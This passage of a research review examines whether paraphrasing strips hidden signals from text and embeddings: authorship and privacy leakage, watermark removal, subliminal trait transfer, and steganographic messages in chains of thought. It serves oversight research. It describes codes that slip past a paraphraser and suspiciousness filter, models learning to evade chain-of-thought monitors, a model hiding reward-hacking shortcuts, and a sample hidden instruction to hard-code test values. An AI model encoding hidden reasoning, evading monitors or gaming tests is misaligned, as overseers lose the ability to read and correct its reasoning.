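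Making the paraphraser more random hid the authors better but damaged the reviews. Utpala and colleagues controlled the randomness by changing the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often when it is raised. In one test, they paraphrased the IMDB reviews with StableLM, a smaller open model. At a temperature of 0.75, an attacker trained on the originals scored 0.37, or 0.53 if retrained on paraphrases. At 1.75, even the retrained attacker scored only 0.14, but a classifier retrained to tell positive reviews from negative ones scored 0.51, about the same as a coin toss.

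The method also has a formal guarantee, called local differential privacy, that applies to every possible attacker. For any two documents D and D′ and any set V of possible paraphrases,

Pr[M(D) ∈ V] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ V], with ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T

Here M is the paraphraser and n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it writes. The model gives each possible next token a score between b₁ and b₂, and T is the temperature. If ε is close to zero, a paraphrase is almost equally likely to have come from either document, so a reader can't learn much about which one it came from. But ε grows with every token, and reaches 4,000 for a 150-token paraphrase with a score range of 20 and a temperature of 1.5. The guarantee then allows one document to be e^4000 times as likely as another to produce the same paraphrase, which rules out almost nothing. Utpala and colleagues therefore judged privacy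 by how well the attacks worked.

### Personal facts

Deleting names and addresses leaves many clues to who someone is. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who mentions being 9 when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now. If an anonymiser deletes only the current age, a reader can still calculate it from the iPhone remark.

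In a test on comments from 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 correctly inferred attributes such as age, sex, location and occupation 86.7% of the time. It was still right 66.3% of the time after a commercial Microsoft Azure tool had masked identifying details. Dipper, a paraphrasing model, improved privacy only slightly and made the comments much less useful. A faithful paraphrase keeps such clues, just as it keeps hidden messages carried by the meaning.

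Staab and colleagues got better results by telling the rewriter what to hide. In each round, one model tried to infer the attributes and explained which clues it had used. Another model then removed those clues or made them vaguer. With GPT-4 in both roles, the final attacker's accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Two rounds with the explanations protected privacy better than five rounds without them.

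This method resembles the adversarial training in the 2018 tweet experiments and has a similar weakness. In the main results, GPT-4 both guided the rewriting and judged whether it worked. Staab and colleagues tried other models as the final attacker and considered the main results representative, but they acknowledge that a more capable attacker, or one with background knowledge, might infer more.

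Some of the remaining 41.6% isn't leakage, because an attacker can guess some attributes correctly without any clue. Other guesses rely on stereotypes. The attacker could still guess that someone discussing shades of lipstick was a woman after the rewriter had removed every direct reference to her sex. Precise facts were easier to hide than broad ones. After three rounds of rewriting, the attacker named the right city in 1.3% of cases and the right country in 46.1%. After Azure's masking, the figures were 24.6% and 59.2%.

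An attacker may also already know some facts about a person and want to find the rest. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A False Sense of Privacy*, using patient descriptions from medical exam questions. They split each description into single facts and gave the attacker three of them, chosen at random and reworded. The attacker searched the sanitised records for the closest match in meaning. The researchers then measured how much of the original description could be inferred from that record, giving partial credit for partial matches.

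| Treatment of the records | Attacker found the right record | Information still inferable | Accuracy on the exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| Azure's masking | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| Removal of personal details, then paraphrasing | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| Three rounds of the method by Staab and colleagues | 54% | 47% | 62% |

Paraphrasing the records preserved nearly all their usefulness and most of the information the attacker wanted. This overlap is hard to avoid here because a patient's symptoms are both private and necessary for answering the question. When Xin and colleagues replaced the records with synthetic ones with a differential privacy guarantee, an attacker could infer only about 10% of the information, but accuracy on the questions fell to 42%, slightly below the model's 44% with no patient description.

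Staab and colleagues' method did better than plain paraphrasing, but it looks for a fixed list of eight attributes, and a medical record contains many others. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no list could be complete, because whether a passage is private depends on context that the text may not contain.

Xin and colleagues also show that changed wording is poor evidence that information has been removed. On a privacy scale from 0 to 1, the paraphrased medical records scored 0.83 when privacy was measured by word overlap and 0.33 when it was measured by meaning.

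### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's text to recognise it later. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) studies a scheme in which a secret rule uses the previous token to mark a quarter of the vocabulary as "green", and the model becomes somewhat more likely to choose a green token next. A detector with the same rule counts the green tokens. In 200 tokens of unwatermarked text, the expected count is about 50, with a standard deviation of about 6. A count of 100 is about 8 standard deviations too high (a z-score of 8), which would almost never happen by chance.

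Paraphrases tend to reuse names, long words and short phrases from the original. Each reused pair of neighbouring tokens keeps its part of the watermark, so the paraphrase still has slightly more green tokens than expected by chance.

Given a watermarked text and an ordinary one, each 200 tokens long, the detector scored the watermarked one higher more than 99.9% of the time. After GPT-3.5 or Dipper had paraphrased the watermarked text, it still did so more than 85% of the time with 200 tokens and more than 90% with 600. Fourteen graduate students also paraphrased watermarked passages, with prizes for those who best removed the watermark while keeping the meaning. They were better at removing it than either model, but the detector still recognised their text after about 800 tokens on average, at a threshold that would wrongly flag only one ordinary text in 100,000.

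Unlike the attacker who tried to identify authors, this detector did not need information about how the paraphraser writes. Paraphrasing weakened the pattern but did not remove it, so more text was enough to detect it.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, nevertheless prove that, under two assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without lowering the quality of the text. The attacker needs no knowledge of the secret rule and can use weaker models than the one that wrote the text. The assumptions are:

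- The attacker can tell whether a new text answers the prompt as well as the original did.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality, and a long enough series of such changes can lead from any good answer to almost any other.

The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the quality hasn't fallen, and repeats. After enough steps, the result barely depends on the starting text. A usable detector must rarely flag text without a watermark, so under any one secret rule only a small share of all good answers can count as watermarked. The final text is therefore very unlikely to be one of them.

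Judging quality is the easier assumption to meet, since a model that can write a good answer can probably recognise one. The condition on the changes is harder to meet, because if good answers form separate clusters with only bad answers between them, the attacker may never get far from the original. At the extreme, a prompt might have only one good answer, but then the developer can't add a watermark without making the answer worse either.

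Zhang and colleagues' attack lowered the average z-scores for three watermarking schemes from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. Where the attack succeeded, GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original text. But the researchers counted a watermark as removed when the score fell below a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary texts, a much higher rate than one in 100,000. Ordinary text has an average z-score of zero, so scores of 1.5 and 1.6 suggest that part of the signal remained and that a detector with more text might have found it.

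The theorem is consistent with the results of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, because their paraphrasers had to keep the meaning. The attack by Zhang and colleagues only has to keep the quality, so it can replace an essay with a different one that would get the same grade. Someone who paraphrases a model's reasoning also has to keep the meaning, since a different argument of equal quality would no longer be the model's own.

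### Traits passed through training data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the procedure, in which researchers tell a teacher that it loves owls, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to owls and train a student, which starts as a copy of the same model, on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original study, such students named the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model.

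A student trained on rewritten text can learn from whatever the rewriting leaves behind, like the retrained attacker in the authorship experiment. The first results suggested that very little was left. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing destroyed the signal. It explains them by comparing the teacher to a random network, whose outputs have no orderly relation to the meaning of its inputs.

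Tests on ordinary language have been less reassuring. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) wanted a student model to learn mathematics from a stronger teacher without learning the teacher's favourite animal. Before training, they had the student paraphrase different parts of the data.

| What the student model paraphrased | Preference for the teacher's animal | Accuracy in mathematics |
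|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 77% |
| The questions only | 22% | 78% |
| The teacher's answers, a section at a time | 11% | 73% |
| The teacher's answers, each as a whole | 5% | 53% |

The more thoroughly the model rewrote the teacher's answers, the less of both the preference and the mathematics those answers passed on. Part of the loss came from shortening, because the model often condensed long solutions when it paraphrased them whole. Paraphrasing the questions did not reduce the mathematics passed on, but it left almost two-thirds of the preference. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) also paraphrased school mathematics questions and found that many of their student models still acquired the trait.

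Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied a more serious trait, willingness to risk harming people to meet a business goal. They trained one version of a teacher model to accept such risks and another to avoid them, had both answer the same science and reasoning questions, and kept only the correct answers. Students based on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, avoided the harmful option in 58.7% of test scenarios after training on the cautious teacher's answers, and in 31.0% after training on the other teacher's.

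The two teachers would have chosen different tokens at only about 2% of the positions in these answers. Leaving those positions out of training reduced the gap between the students from 27.7 points to 19.6. With a different student model, Granite-4.1-8B, the gap fell from 23.5 points to 9.5. Leaving out the same number of other positions did not have this effect, so these few word choices carried much of the signal, but not all of it. When Tang and Yen had other models rewrite the answers, the students still differed, and the rewriting sometimes introduced shifts that depended on the rewriting model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Phantom Transfer* that a teacher's attitudes could reach students from other model families even after another model had paraphrased every answer.

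Nobody has fully explained what survives paraphrasing. Some of the signal may come from which texts were kept. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed between 39% and 84% of the outputs of teachers with a trait, but almost none of the outputs of teachers without one. The selection of remaining texts could therefore reveal the trait even if no single text did, and paraphrasing each text would not change the selection. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because the trait also passed between larger models whose outputs mostly got through the filter. The amount of data can also matter, as it does for watermarks. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that a trait can become easier to detect in the student as the teacher supplies more examples.

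Developers can also use watermarks to find out whether someone has trained a student on their model's text. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested whether rewriting the text first would prevent this. In one set of tests, the main detector still identified every student after mild rewriting. After moderate rewriting it identified none, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of other models. Another method, which runs the training text through the student, identified 13% of students when the developer had only the original text and 73% when the developer also had the rewritten version. The students were the same in both cases, so the increase came from having the rewritten text.

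A paraphraser can also add a signal. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. They discarded any paraphrase that another model judged unfaithful, then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. This copy named the dolphin as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction. The effect was almost as large, at 18 points, when the sentences were insults about dolphins. The effect varied by animal, with 11 points for eagles, 2 to 3 for elephants and wolves, and no clear effect for owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the same kind of transfer with Llama-3.1-8B and tigers.

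In these experiments, the paraphraser and the student were copies of the same model. Roger and Greenblatt wanted to avoid this arrangement when they proposed using a different, trusted model to paraphrase reasoning. Tang and Yen's results suggest that using a different model reduces the danger but may not eliminate it, since their rewriters influenced students from other model families.

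## How far does the comparison between embeddings and reasoning text hold?

The results of concept erasure in embeddings are a good reason to distrust a test that finds no hidden signal left after paraphrasing. They are weaker evidence that paraphrasing will fail, because many erasure methods removed only the information that one kind of classifier could use, while a paraphraser changes the wording without targeting any particular classifier. A small leak also matters less for hidden reasoning, which usually needs more bits of information than discrimination does.

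### The argument

The argument from embeddings to text runs as follows:

1. Attributes that a weak probe could no longer find were often still available to a stronger or freshly trained one.
2. Researchers have judged paraphrasing with readers of limited strength.
3. So when a test finds that paraphrasing removed a hidden message, the finding deserves doubt.

The history of erasure supports the claim about probes, but the argument is strong only if paraphrasing shares the causes of those failures. The encoders in the 2018 tweet experiments learned to defeat one adversary, and LEACE guards only against linear probes. Both methods removed only what a chosen kind of reader could use. When a paraphraser picks new wording at random, the signal in the original wording is lost to every reader, including ones far stronger than any in the tests, and a signal can survive only in what the paraphraser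 copies.

An auditor with a weak reader can still miss copied features. For example, after ChatGPT paraphrased a set of film reviews, an attacker retrained on paraphrases identified the authors about twice as well as one trained on the originals. This is better evidence about paraphrasing than any of the embedding results because it doesn't depend on an analogy.

The readers in the main tests of paraphrasing were limited, because neither the decoders in the 2023 experiments nor the models that judged loan applications had trained on paraphrased answers. The senders in 2023 were purpose-built programs, which may have hidden more than a model could. But Roger and Greenblatt point out that the tests could also understate how much a model can hide, because after long reinforcement learning it might exploit irregularities of language that human designers would miss.

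A low figure therefore shows that these codes and decoders worked badly together after paraphrasing. A better pair might preserve more of the signal. We can't estimate how much more from the embedding results, because what survived erasure ranged from almost nothing to almost everything.

### What makes text harder to clean

Erasers such as LEACE, and any method that penalises HSIC, need labels for the group each embedding belongs to. Nobody has such labels for hidden reasoning, because nobody knows which texts contain a message or what it would be. A paraphraser therefore can't target the message and has to rewrite everything that might carry one. LEACE could remove 18 part-of-speech labels by deleting 17 dimensions and leaving the rest alone, whereas the harsh paraphraser damaged the content of about one in six loan summaries.

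A model that reasons in text may also adapt, because it may get a higher reward if its hidden steps survive, whereas the model that embeds a CV gains nothing if gender gets past the eraser. Even a crude adaptation can work. Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5-Turbo score answers for suspiciousness and penalised those that scored above 0.5. They then changed two of their codes to run the same check first and replace any answer that failed it with an ordinary one. One of these codes, which hid messages in invented acronyms, still got an average of 2 bits per answer past the paraphraser, with no penalty for suspiciousness and only a small loss of quality.

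Schulz describes experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which models learned to evade a monitor completely after enough reinforcement learning. That monitor read the reasoning without rewriting it, so the result shows that models can adapt to an overseer, but not that they could evade a paraphraser as completely.

The intended reader of a code hidden in reasoning text is often the model that wrote it, later in the same answer. An attacker on embeddings has to learn from examples how an attribute shows up in the vectors, but a model reading its own reasoning may already have the code in its weights, so it doesn't need to be given a key. Once its weights are fixed, however, it can't retrain on paraphrased text, and retraining is what made fresh attackers so effective. The comparison with fresh attackers is therefore closest when the model trains with the paraphraser in place.

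Paraphrasing also leaves the model other ways to recover what was removed. A hiring model that receives only a cleaned embedding has no other source for the applicant's gender, whereas a model that continues from paraphrased reasoning still has the original question and can recompute anything it doesn't need to write down to work out. In Roger and Greenblatt's political experiment, the user's biography was still in the prompt, but GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't use it properly without first recording the election year. A stronger model might not need to record the year, in which case paraphrasing would make no difference.

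Schulz draws on a distinction between reasoning a model needs to reach its answer and reasoning it writes to justify an answer it could have reached anyway. Paraphrasing can interrupt hidden steps only in the first case. Even then, some of the benefit of writing out reasoning may not depend on the words. Schulz cites work by Pfau and colleagues in which models did better after producing meaningless filler, because each extra token lets a model do more computation. A paraphrase of about the same length would still allow that extra computation.

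OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that this route is becoming easier for models to use. Models that initial training made better at predicting text could also do more reasoning without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over the contents of its chain of thought, which would make adaptation easier. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how well overseers can monitor a model, but OpenAI expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

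### What makes it easier

Text can carry much less information than a model's internal vectors. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, and usually far fewer, because the context makes most tokens easy to predict. Roger and Greenblatt found that answers to maths questions from Llama 2 7B, a small open model, averaged 807 characters and 521 bits of entropy, a measure of the uncertainty about which text the model would write. At that rate, 20 kilobytes of ordinary text would contain about 13,000 bits of entropy, including all the choices that affect its meaning.

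This advantage is small for gender, which takes only one bit and fits easily in either medium. It matters when the hidden content is long.

A paraphraser can also choose at random between wordings that mean the same thing, and an adversary can't reverse a random choice. Many erasers instead apply a fixed formula, which an adversary may be able to reverse, as happened with the edit that matched the means and covariances of toxic and non-toxic prompts. Developers could also add random noise to embeddings, but they don't have a ready supply of vectors with the same meaning, as they do with phrases. Repetition helps the adversary in both cases. The noisy X-ray embeddings failed when the test used several outputs for the same patient, and a message repeated across many paraphrased passages could get through in the same way.

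Finally, a leak that is serious for fairness or privacy may be useless for reasoning. If an employer has 100,000 applicants, half of them women, a gap of 2 percentage points in interview rates means that 1,000 fewer women get an interview. A hidden calculation is less tolerant of a weak signal, because each step depends on the one before. Suppose that a model keeps a running yes-or-no result, reads it back from paraphrased text and updates it, k times in a row. If each reading is right with probability p and every misreading flips the result, the final result is right with probability

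½ + ½(2p − 1)ᵏ

After ten steps, the final result is right 55% of the time if each reading is 90% accurate, and is in practice no better than a coin toss if each reading is 60% accurate.

The writer could repeat each result to make it more reliable, but this uses up space. When a reader recovers each choice of word with 60% accuracy, a choice carries only 0.029 bits, so one dependable bit requires at least 35 choices. Learning is a separate obstacle. Schulz and colleagues found that models learn to pass messages inside innocuous text more easily than they learn to reason inside it.

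None of this protects against a message that has to get through only once. In the political experiment, one bit was enough, and the model could benefit even if it read that bit correctly only slightly more than half the time.

### What 60 bits could hold

Roger and Greenblatt report that paraphrasing left at most 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a 20-kilobyte chain of thought, or roughly 3,300 words, could carry at most 60 hidden bits. The table compares this with the size of some possible messages.

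| Message | Bits needed | Does it fit in 60 bits? |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no decision | 1 | Yes, 60 times |
| One of 18 election years | 4.2 | Yes, 14 times |
| A place on the Earth's surface, to the nearest square metre | 49 | Yes, once |
| An encryption key of standard length | 128 | No |
| The six partial products in multiplying two six-digit numbers by hand | about 140 | No |

Sixty bits could also hold a sentence. At the entropy rate of the maths answers, 60 bits correspond to about 93 characters, nearly enough for "The tests only check the output format, so hard-code the expected values and skip the sorting." This assumes perfect compression, which requires the writer and the reader to predict each next word identically. Two different models would struggle to do that, but a model reading its own text at least has the same weights.

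So 60 bits is too little for most long calculations, but enough for a decision, a location or a short instruction. It would be enough for more tasks if the model did most of its reasoning internally and wrote down only its conclusions.

The figure is also an average, so individual passages may differ widely from it. An average of 2 bits per answer could mean that 8% of answers deliver a complete 30-bit message and the rest deliver nothing. A 20-kilobyte chain of thought is about as long as 27 of the maths answers, so about two complete messages would get through. That may be enough for an instruction that the writer can repeat until it arrives, but it is useless for a calculation that needs every step.

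The 60-bit figure isn't a firm upper limit either. Roger and Greenblatt's conclusion applies to paraphrasers that see the question, and it assumes that developers also penalise abnormal text. The calculation extrapolates from answers of about a kilobyte to a much longer text by assuming that each kilobyte leaks independently, but a long chain of thought gives a writer more chances to repeat a message and correct errors. However, the codes might do worse in a real chain of thought, because a model would have to use them while solving a problem.

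### Separating the message from the meaning

The closest parallel is that, in both cases, an attribute can be removed without other losses only if it is separable from the rest of the content. The guarantee by Simai and colleagues assumes that the two are independent, and they note that otherwise it may be impossible to both erase the attribute completely and preserve all the content. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) prioritizes erasure in such cases, accepting a less useful embedding in order to remove nearly all the information about the attribute.

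For a paraphraser, the hidden message M takes the place of the attribute, and the meaning U takes the place of the other content. If Z is the paraphrase, then

I(M;U) ≤ I(M;Z) + H(U|Z)

The left side is how much the meaning reveals about the message. The right side adds the information about the message that survives the paraphrase to the amount of meaning that a reader can no longer recover. The inequality holds because a reader who had the paraphrase and learned the missing part of the meaning would know at least as much about the message as the meaning reveals, and the missing part can't supply more bits about the message than it takes to specify that part.

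Suppose a model explains inflation with an example from one of eight countries, all equally suitable, and uses the choice of country to send 3 bits. If the paraphraser keeps the country, all 3 bits get through. If it substitutes a random country from the eight, it removes the message, but the reader no longer learns which country the model chose. A better paraphraser can't avoid this trade-off. The same trade-off applies to embeddings, with the erased attribute in place of the message, which is why erasing gender from biographies can also remove information about profession.

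Whether the lost meaning matters depends on what the text is for. If someone asked about inflation in general, the paraphraser can use any of the eight countries. If they asked about Argentina, the paraphraser must keep Argentina, but the writer had to name it too and so couldn't have used the choice of country to send a hidden message. The danger is when the writer can choose a detail freely but the paraphraser keeps it because it looks essential.

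Roger and Greenblatt give an extreme example, a program that needs a large prime number for encryption. Many primes would work equally well, so a 1,024-bit prime can hide a message of about 1,000 bits, roughly 17 times as much as the whole 20-kilobyte chain of thought can carry after paraphrasing. A paraphraser might identify the number as suspicious and still be unable to produce another prime. One with access to ordinary software could generate a new prime easily, provided it recognised that any would do. Roger and Greenblatt propose limiting the writer's freedom beforehand by penalising primes that don't come from a common cryptographic library. Coding standards could similarly fix the order of steps that a programmer could otherwise swap.

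The comparison is weaker for deciding what counts as the message. Concept erasure uses labels to decide this. A paraphraser has no labels, so it has to judge, sentence by sentence, which choices could have been different without changing the message.

Overseers also want paraphrasing to preserve some of the content. If a model writes openly that it plans to cheat on a test, the plan is part of the meaning, and a good paraphrase keeps it. Removing the plan would make the reasoning look cleaner but leave overseers less informed.

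### Google's accident

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a training penalty for shortcuts (earning a reward without properly doing the task) accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

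Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The figures come from an existing small training run, not part of any production model, which Google analysed to estimate the effect of training on the reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

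If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, 1,000 shortcuts at the start became 1,260 by the end, an increase of about a quarter. The number the model took without mentioning them rose from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned fell only from 888 to about 801. An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the number of shortcuts had fallen by three-fifths.

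This resembles an encoder trained against one adversary. In both cases, training reduced the signs that one detector responded to, but researchers found by other means that what they cared about had persisted. They trained a new classifier on the tweets, and at Google they examined the solutions.

The two cases differ in where the evidence of a remaining signal was found. The new classifier read the same embeddings as the adversary, so the information about race must still have been in them. At Google, the evidence came from the solutions, and the published figures don't show that the reasoning still contained the shortcuts in a hidden form. The model may have stopped writing about them, in which case the chain of thought would contain no hidden signal for a stronger reader to decode or a paraphraser to remove.

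Earlier work leaves the same gap. *CoT Monitoring*, by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, reported in 2025 that adding a monitor of the reasoning to the training reward could produce more capable and better-aligned agents if the optimisation was light. According to Schulz and colleagues, that work also showed that training against a monitor teaches a model to obscure the reasoning the monitor penalises, but did not show that the model used the suppressed reasoning to compute its answers.

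The penalty at Google also changed the model, whereas a paraphraser added after training changes only the text. The paraphraser therefore gives the model no new incentive to omit a shortcut from its reasoning.

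## How strong must an adversary be before a failed attack means anything?

A failed attack shows that one adversary could not recover the signal with the methods and data it had. The failure means more if the adversary trained on cleaned examples, knew how the cleaning worked, and was tested on enough cases to reveal a small leak. But no number of failed attacks proves that a signal is gone. Ruling out every adversary requires a cleaning method that limits how much information can get through, for example by allowing only a few possible outputs or by adding a calculated amount of noise.

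These attacks need labels, so they suit cases where the auditor already knows the signal, such as each applicant's gender or a message the auditor planted.

### A ladder of adversaries

| Adversary | What its failure shows | Who might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | The cleaner learned to beat this opponent | A new classifier of the same kind |
| A fresh copy of it | This design can't learn the signal from this much data | A different design |
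| A linear probe | No weighted sum has a lower average loss than a constant guess | A nonlinear probe |
| Several tuned nonlinear families | The common kinds of classifier don't find the signal | Someone who knows how the cleaner works |
| One retrained on cleaned data, with knowledge of the cleaner | Knowing the method doesn't help at this scale | Someone with more data or computing power |
| The same, with more data and computing power | Any leak in a single message is small or very hard to find | Someone who collects many messages |
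| One that pools many messages about the same attribute | That many messages don't add up to a usable signal | Someone with even more messages, or with the key to a code |

The order is only approximate. A linear probe can represent fewer patterns than most adversaries used in training, but its failure is easier to interpret. Standard training reliably finds the best weights for logistic regression, so if the probe fails, either no linear predictor would work or there was too little data. A neural network can fail just because its training went badly. Simai and colleagues therefore trained each neural probe three times from different starting weights and counted only the most accurate. They also say that the network used in much earlier work, with a single hidden layer of 100 units, would underestimate leakage and so make erasure look more effective than it was.

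Which method looks safest can depend on whether the adversary knows how the signal was removed. In a test on toxic prompts, undoing the reversible edit raised the accuracy of fresh probes from 71.3% to 84.9%, so the probes had not learned the reversal from examples alone. Another method rebuilt each internal state from a shorter code and had no exact inverse, and probes scored 77.1% on its output. An auditor who used only fresh probes would therefore have ranked the reversible edit as safer.

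An attacker who knows which model did the paraphrasing can simply run labelled texts through it and train on the results, as the attackers who identified film reviewers did.

### How many test cases a small leak needs

Suppose that an attack is right 52% of the time on a balanced two-valued attribute, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no leak. The number of test cases needed is about

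n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.4996) / 0.02)² ≈ 4,900

The figures 0.5 and 0.4996 are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer at true accuracies of 50% and 52%. The multiplier 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, 0.84 sets the chance of detection, and 0.02 is the leak. Halving the leak roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, to about 19,600 for an attack with 51% accuracy. An attack with 60% accuracy needs only about 190.

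Many tests are smaller than this. Anwar and colleagues found 52% accuracy for one wording signal after harsh paraphrasing, but they tested 1,000 loan summaries, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 55%.

### Pooling many messages

An adversary who can guess an attribute from one message with 52% accuracy can do much better by guessing separately from 1,000 messages by the same person and taking a majority vote. On average 520 guesses are right, with a standard deviation of 15.8 if the errors are independent. The vote is wrong only if fewer than 500 guesses are right, which is 1.27 standard deviations below the average and happens about 10% of the time. The vote is therefore right about 90% of the time, compared with about 66% for 100 messages and 99.8% for 5,000.

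An auditor with 1,000 labelled test cases would detect this 52% attack only about a quarter of the time, because the auditor has to rule out chance. The adversary only has to pick the likelier answer, so a leak too small for the auditor to detect can still expose someone who writes a lot.

The calculation depends heavily on errors being independent from message to message. If a woman writes like most men in the training data, the adversary will misclassify her in message after message. If the errors in any two of a person's messages have a correlation of just 0.01, then 1,000 messages provide only as much information as about 91 independent ones, and the vote is right about 65% of the time. Testing pooling directly, on people with many messages, is safer than extrapolating from single messages.

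Pooling also requires repeated messages about the same attribute. An employer may see only one CV per applicant, but a social network has thousands of posts by one user, and a model can repeat a hidden instruction throughout a long chain of thought.

### Reporting the result

The headline figure should be the best adversary's score, because an average over attacks would hide the one that worked. Akbari and colleagues report leakage this way. But luck inflates the best score when there are many attacks. If ten useless and unrelated attacks are each tested on 1,000 cases, the best of them will score about 52.4% on average. Auditors can avoid this by choosing the best attack on one set of data and scoring it on another.

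An attack's score also needs a baseline and a confidence interval. For a simple test, the baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the largest group, which Akbari and colleagues place at the origin of their plots. The upper end of the interval matters most when the claim is that a signal has gone, because an attack that scores 51% on 1,000 cases may have a true accuracy of 54%. The interval covers only that trained attack, and both the cleaning and the attack's training vary from run to run, so the auditor should repeat both.

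A single score doesn't show whether the adversary had reached its limit. A better report plots leakage against both probe size and the number of training examples. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, a richer adversary would probably do better. The result can also depend on sample size. For example, the statistical test by Simai and colleagues found race in the erased tweets only when the samples were larger than 1,000.

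A flat curve is more reassuring, but it can still mislead. Suppose each coordinate of an embedding is positive or negative at random, and the attribute is whether the number of negatives among 30 of them is even. Any 29 of those signs reveal nothing about the attribute, and a lookup table for all 30 would need about a billion rows. An ordinary probe might stay at 50% accuracy at any realistic size. But an adversary who suspected this kind of rule could work it out from a few dozen examples with simple algebra.

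Usefulness should be plotted alongside leakage, because replacing every embedding with zeros would give a perfect leakage score while making the embeddings useless. Akbari and colleagues measure both after every round of erasure, tracing a curve from the original embeddings to full erasure. Readers can then compare how useful the embeddings remain under two methods at the same level of leakage.

### Probes that memorise

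A strong probe can also score well by memorising labels for individual words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, using embeddings from the language model ELMo. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a verb. The probe can't learn this control task from grammar, so it has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is their name for the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

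| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it was much better at memorising. Its high score is therefore weaker evidence of how the embeddings represent grammar. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

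An auditor of tweets cleaned of gender signals could give each author a random label. If a probe trained on some of each author's tweets can predict the label from the rest, it is recognising authors, and it may be predicting gender the same way. Testing on authors absent from the training data removes this shortcut.

If an attack takes the shortcut of recognising people, whether that matters depends on the purpose of the audit. The shortcut weakens a claim that the embeddings contain general signs of gender. In a privacy audit, the attack has still succeeded, and low selectivity is no reason to dismiss it.

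Control tasks also have a flaw. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that embeddings can't contain the answers to a random task. An embedding that identifies a word contains enough information to determine the word's random label, so success on the control task doesn't come from the probe alone.

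The best control depends on which shortcut the auditor suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an internal state copied from a chain of thought would lead a model to the right answer. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising only a state's position. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 28 percentage points of AUROC for one model and 26 for the other.

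### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured both a probe's accuracy and the effort it needs to get there. They imagine that Alice and Bob have the same embeddings, but only Alice has the labels, which she sends to Bob in as few bits as possible.

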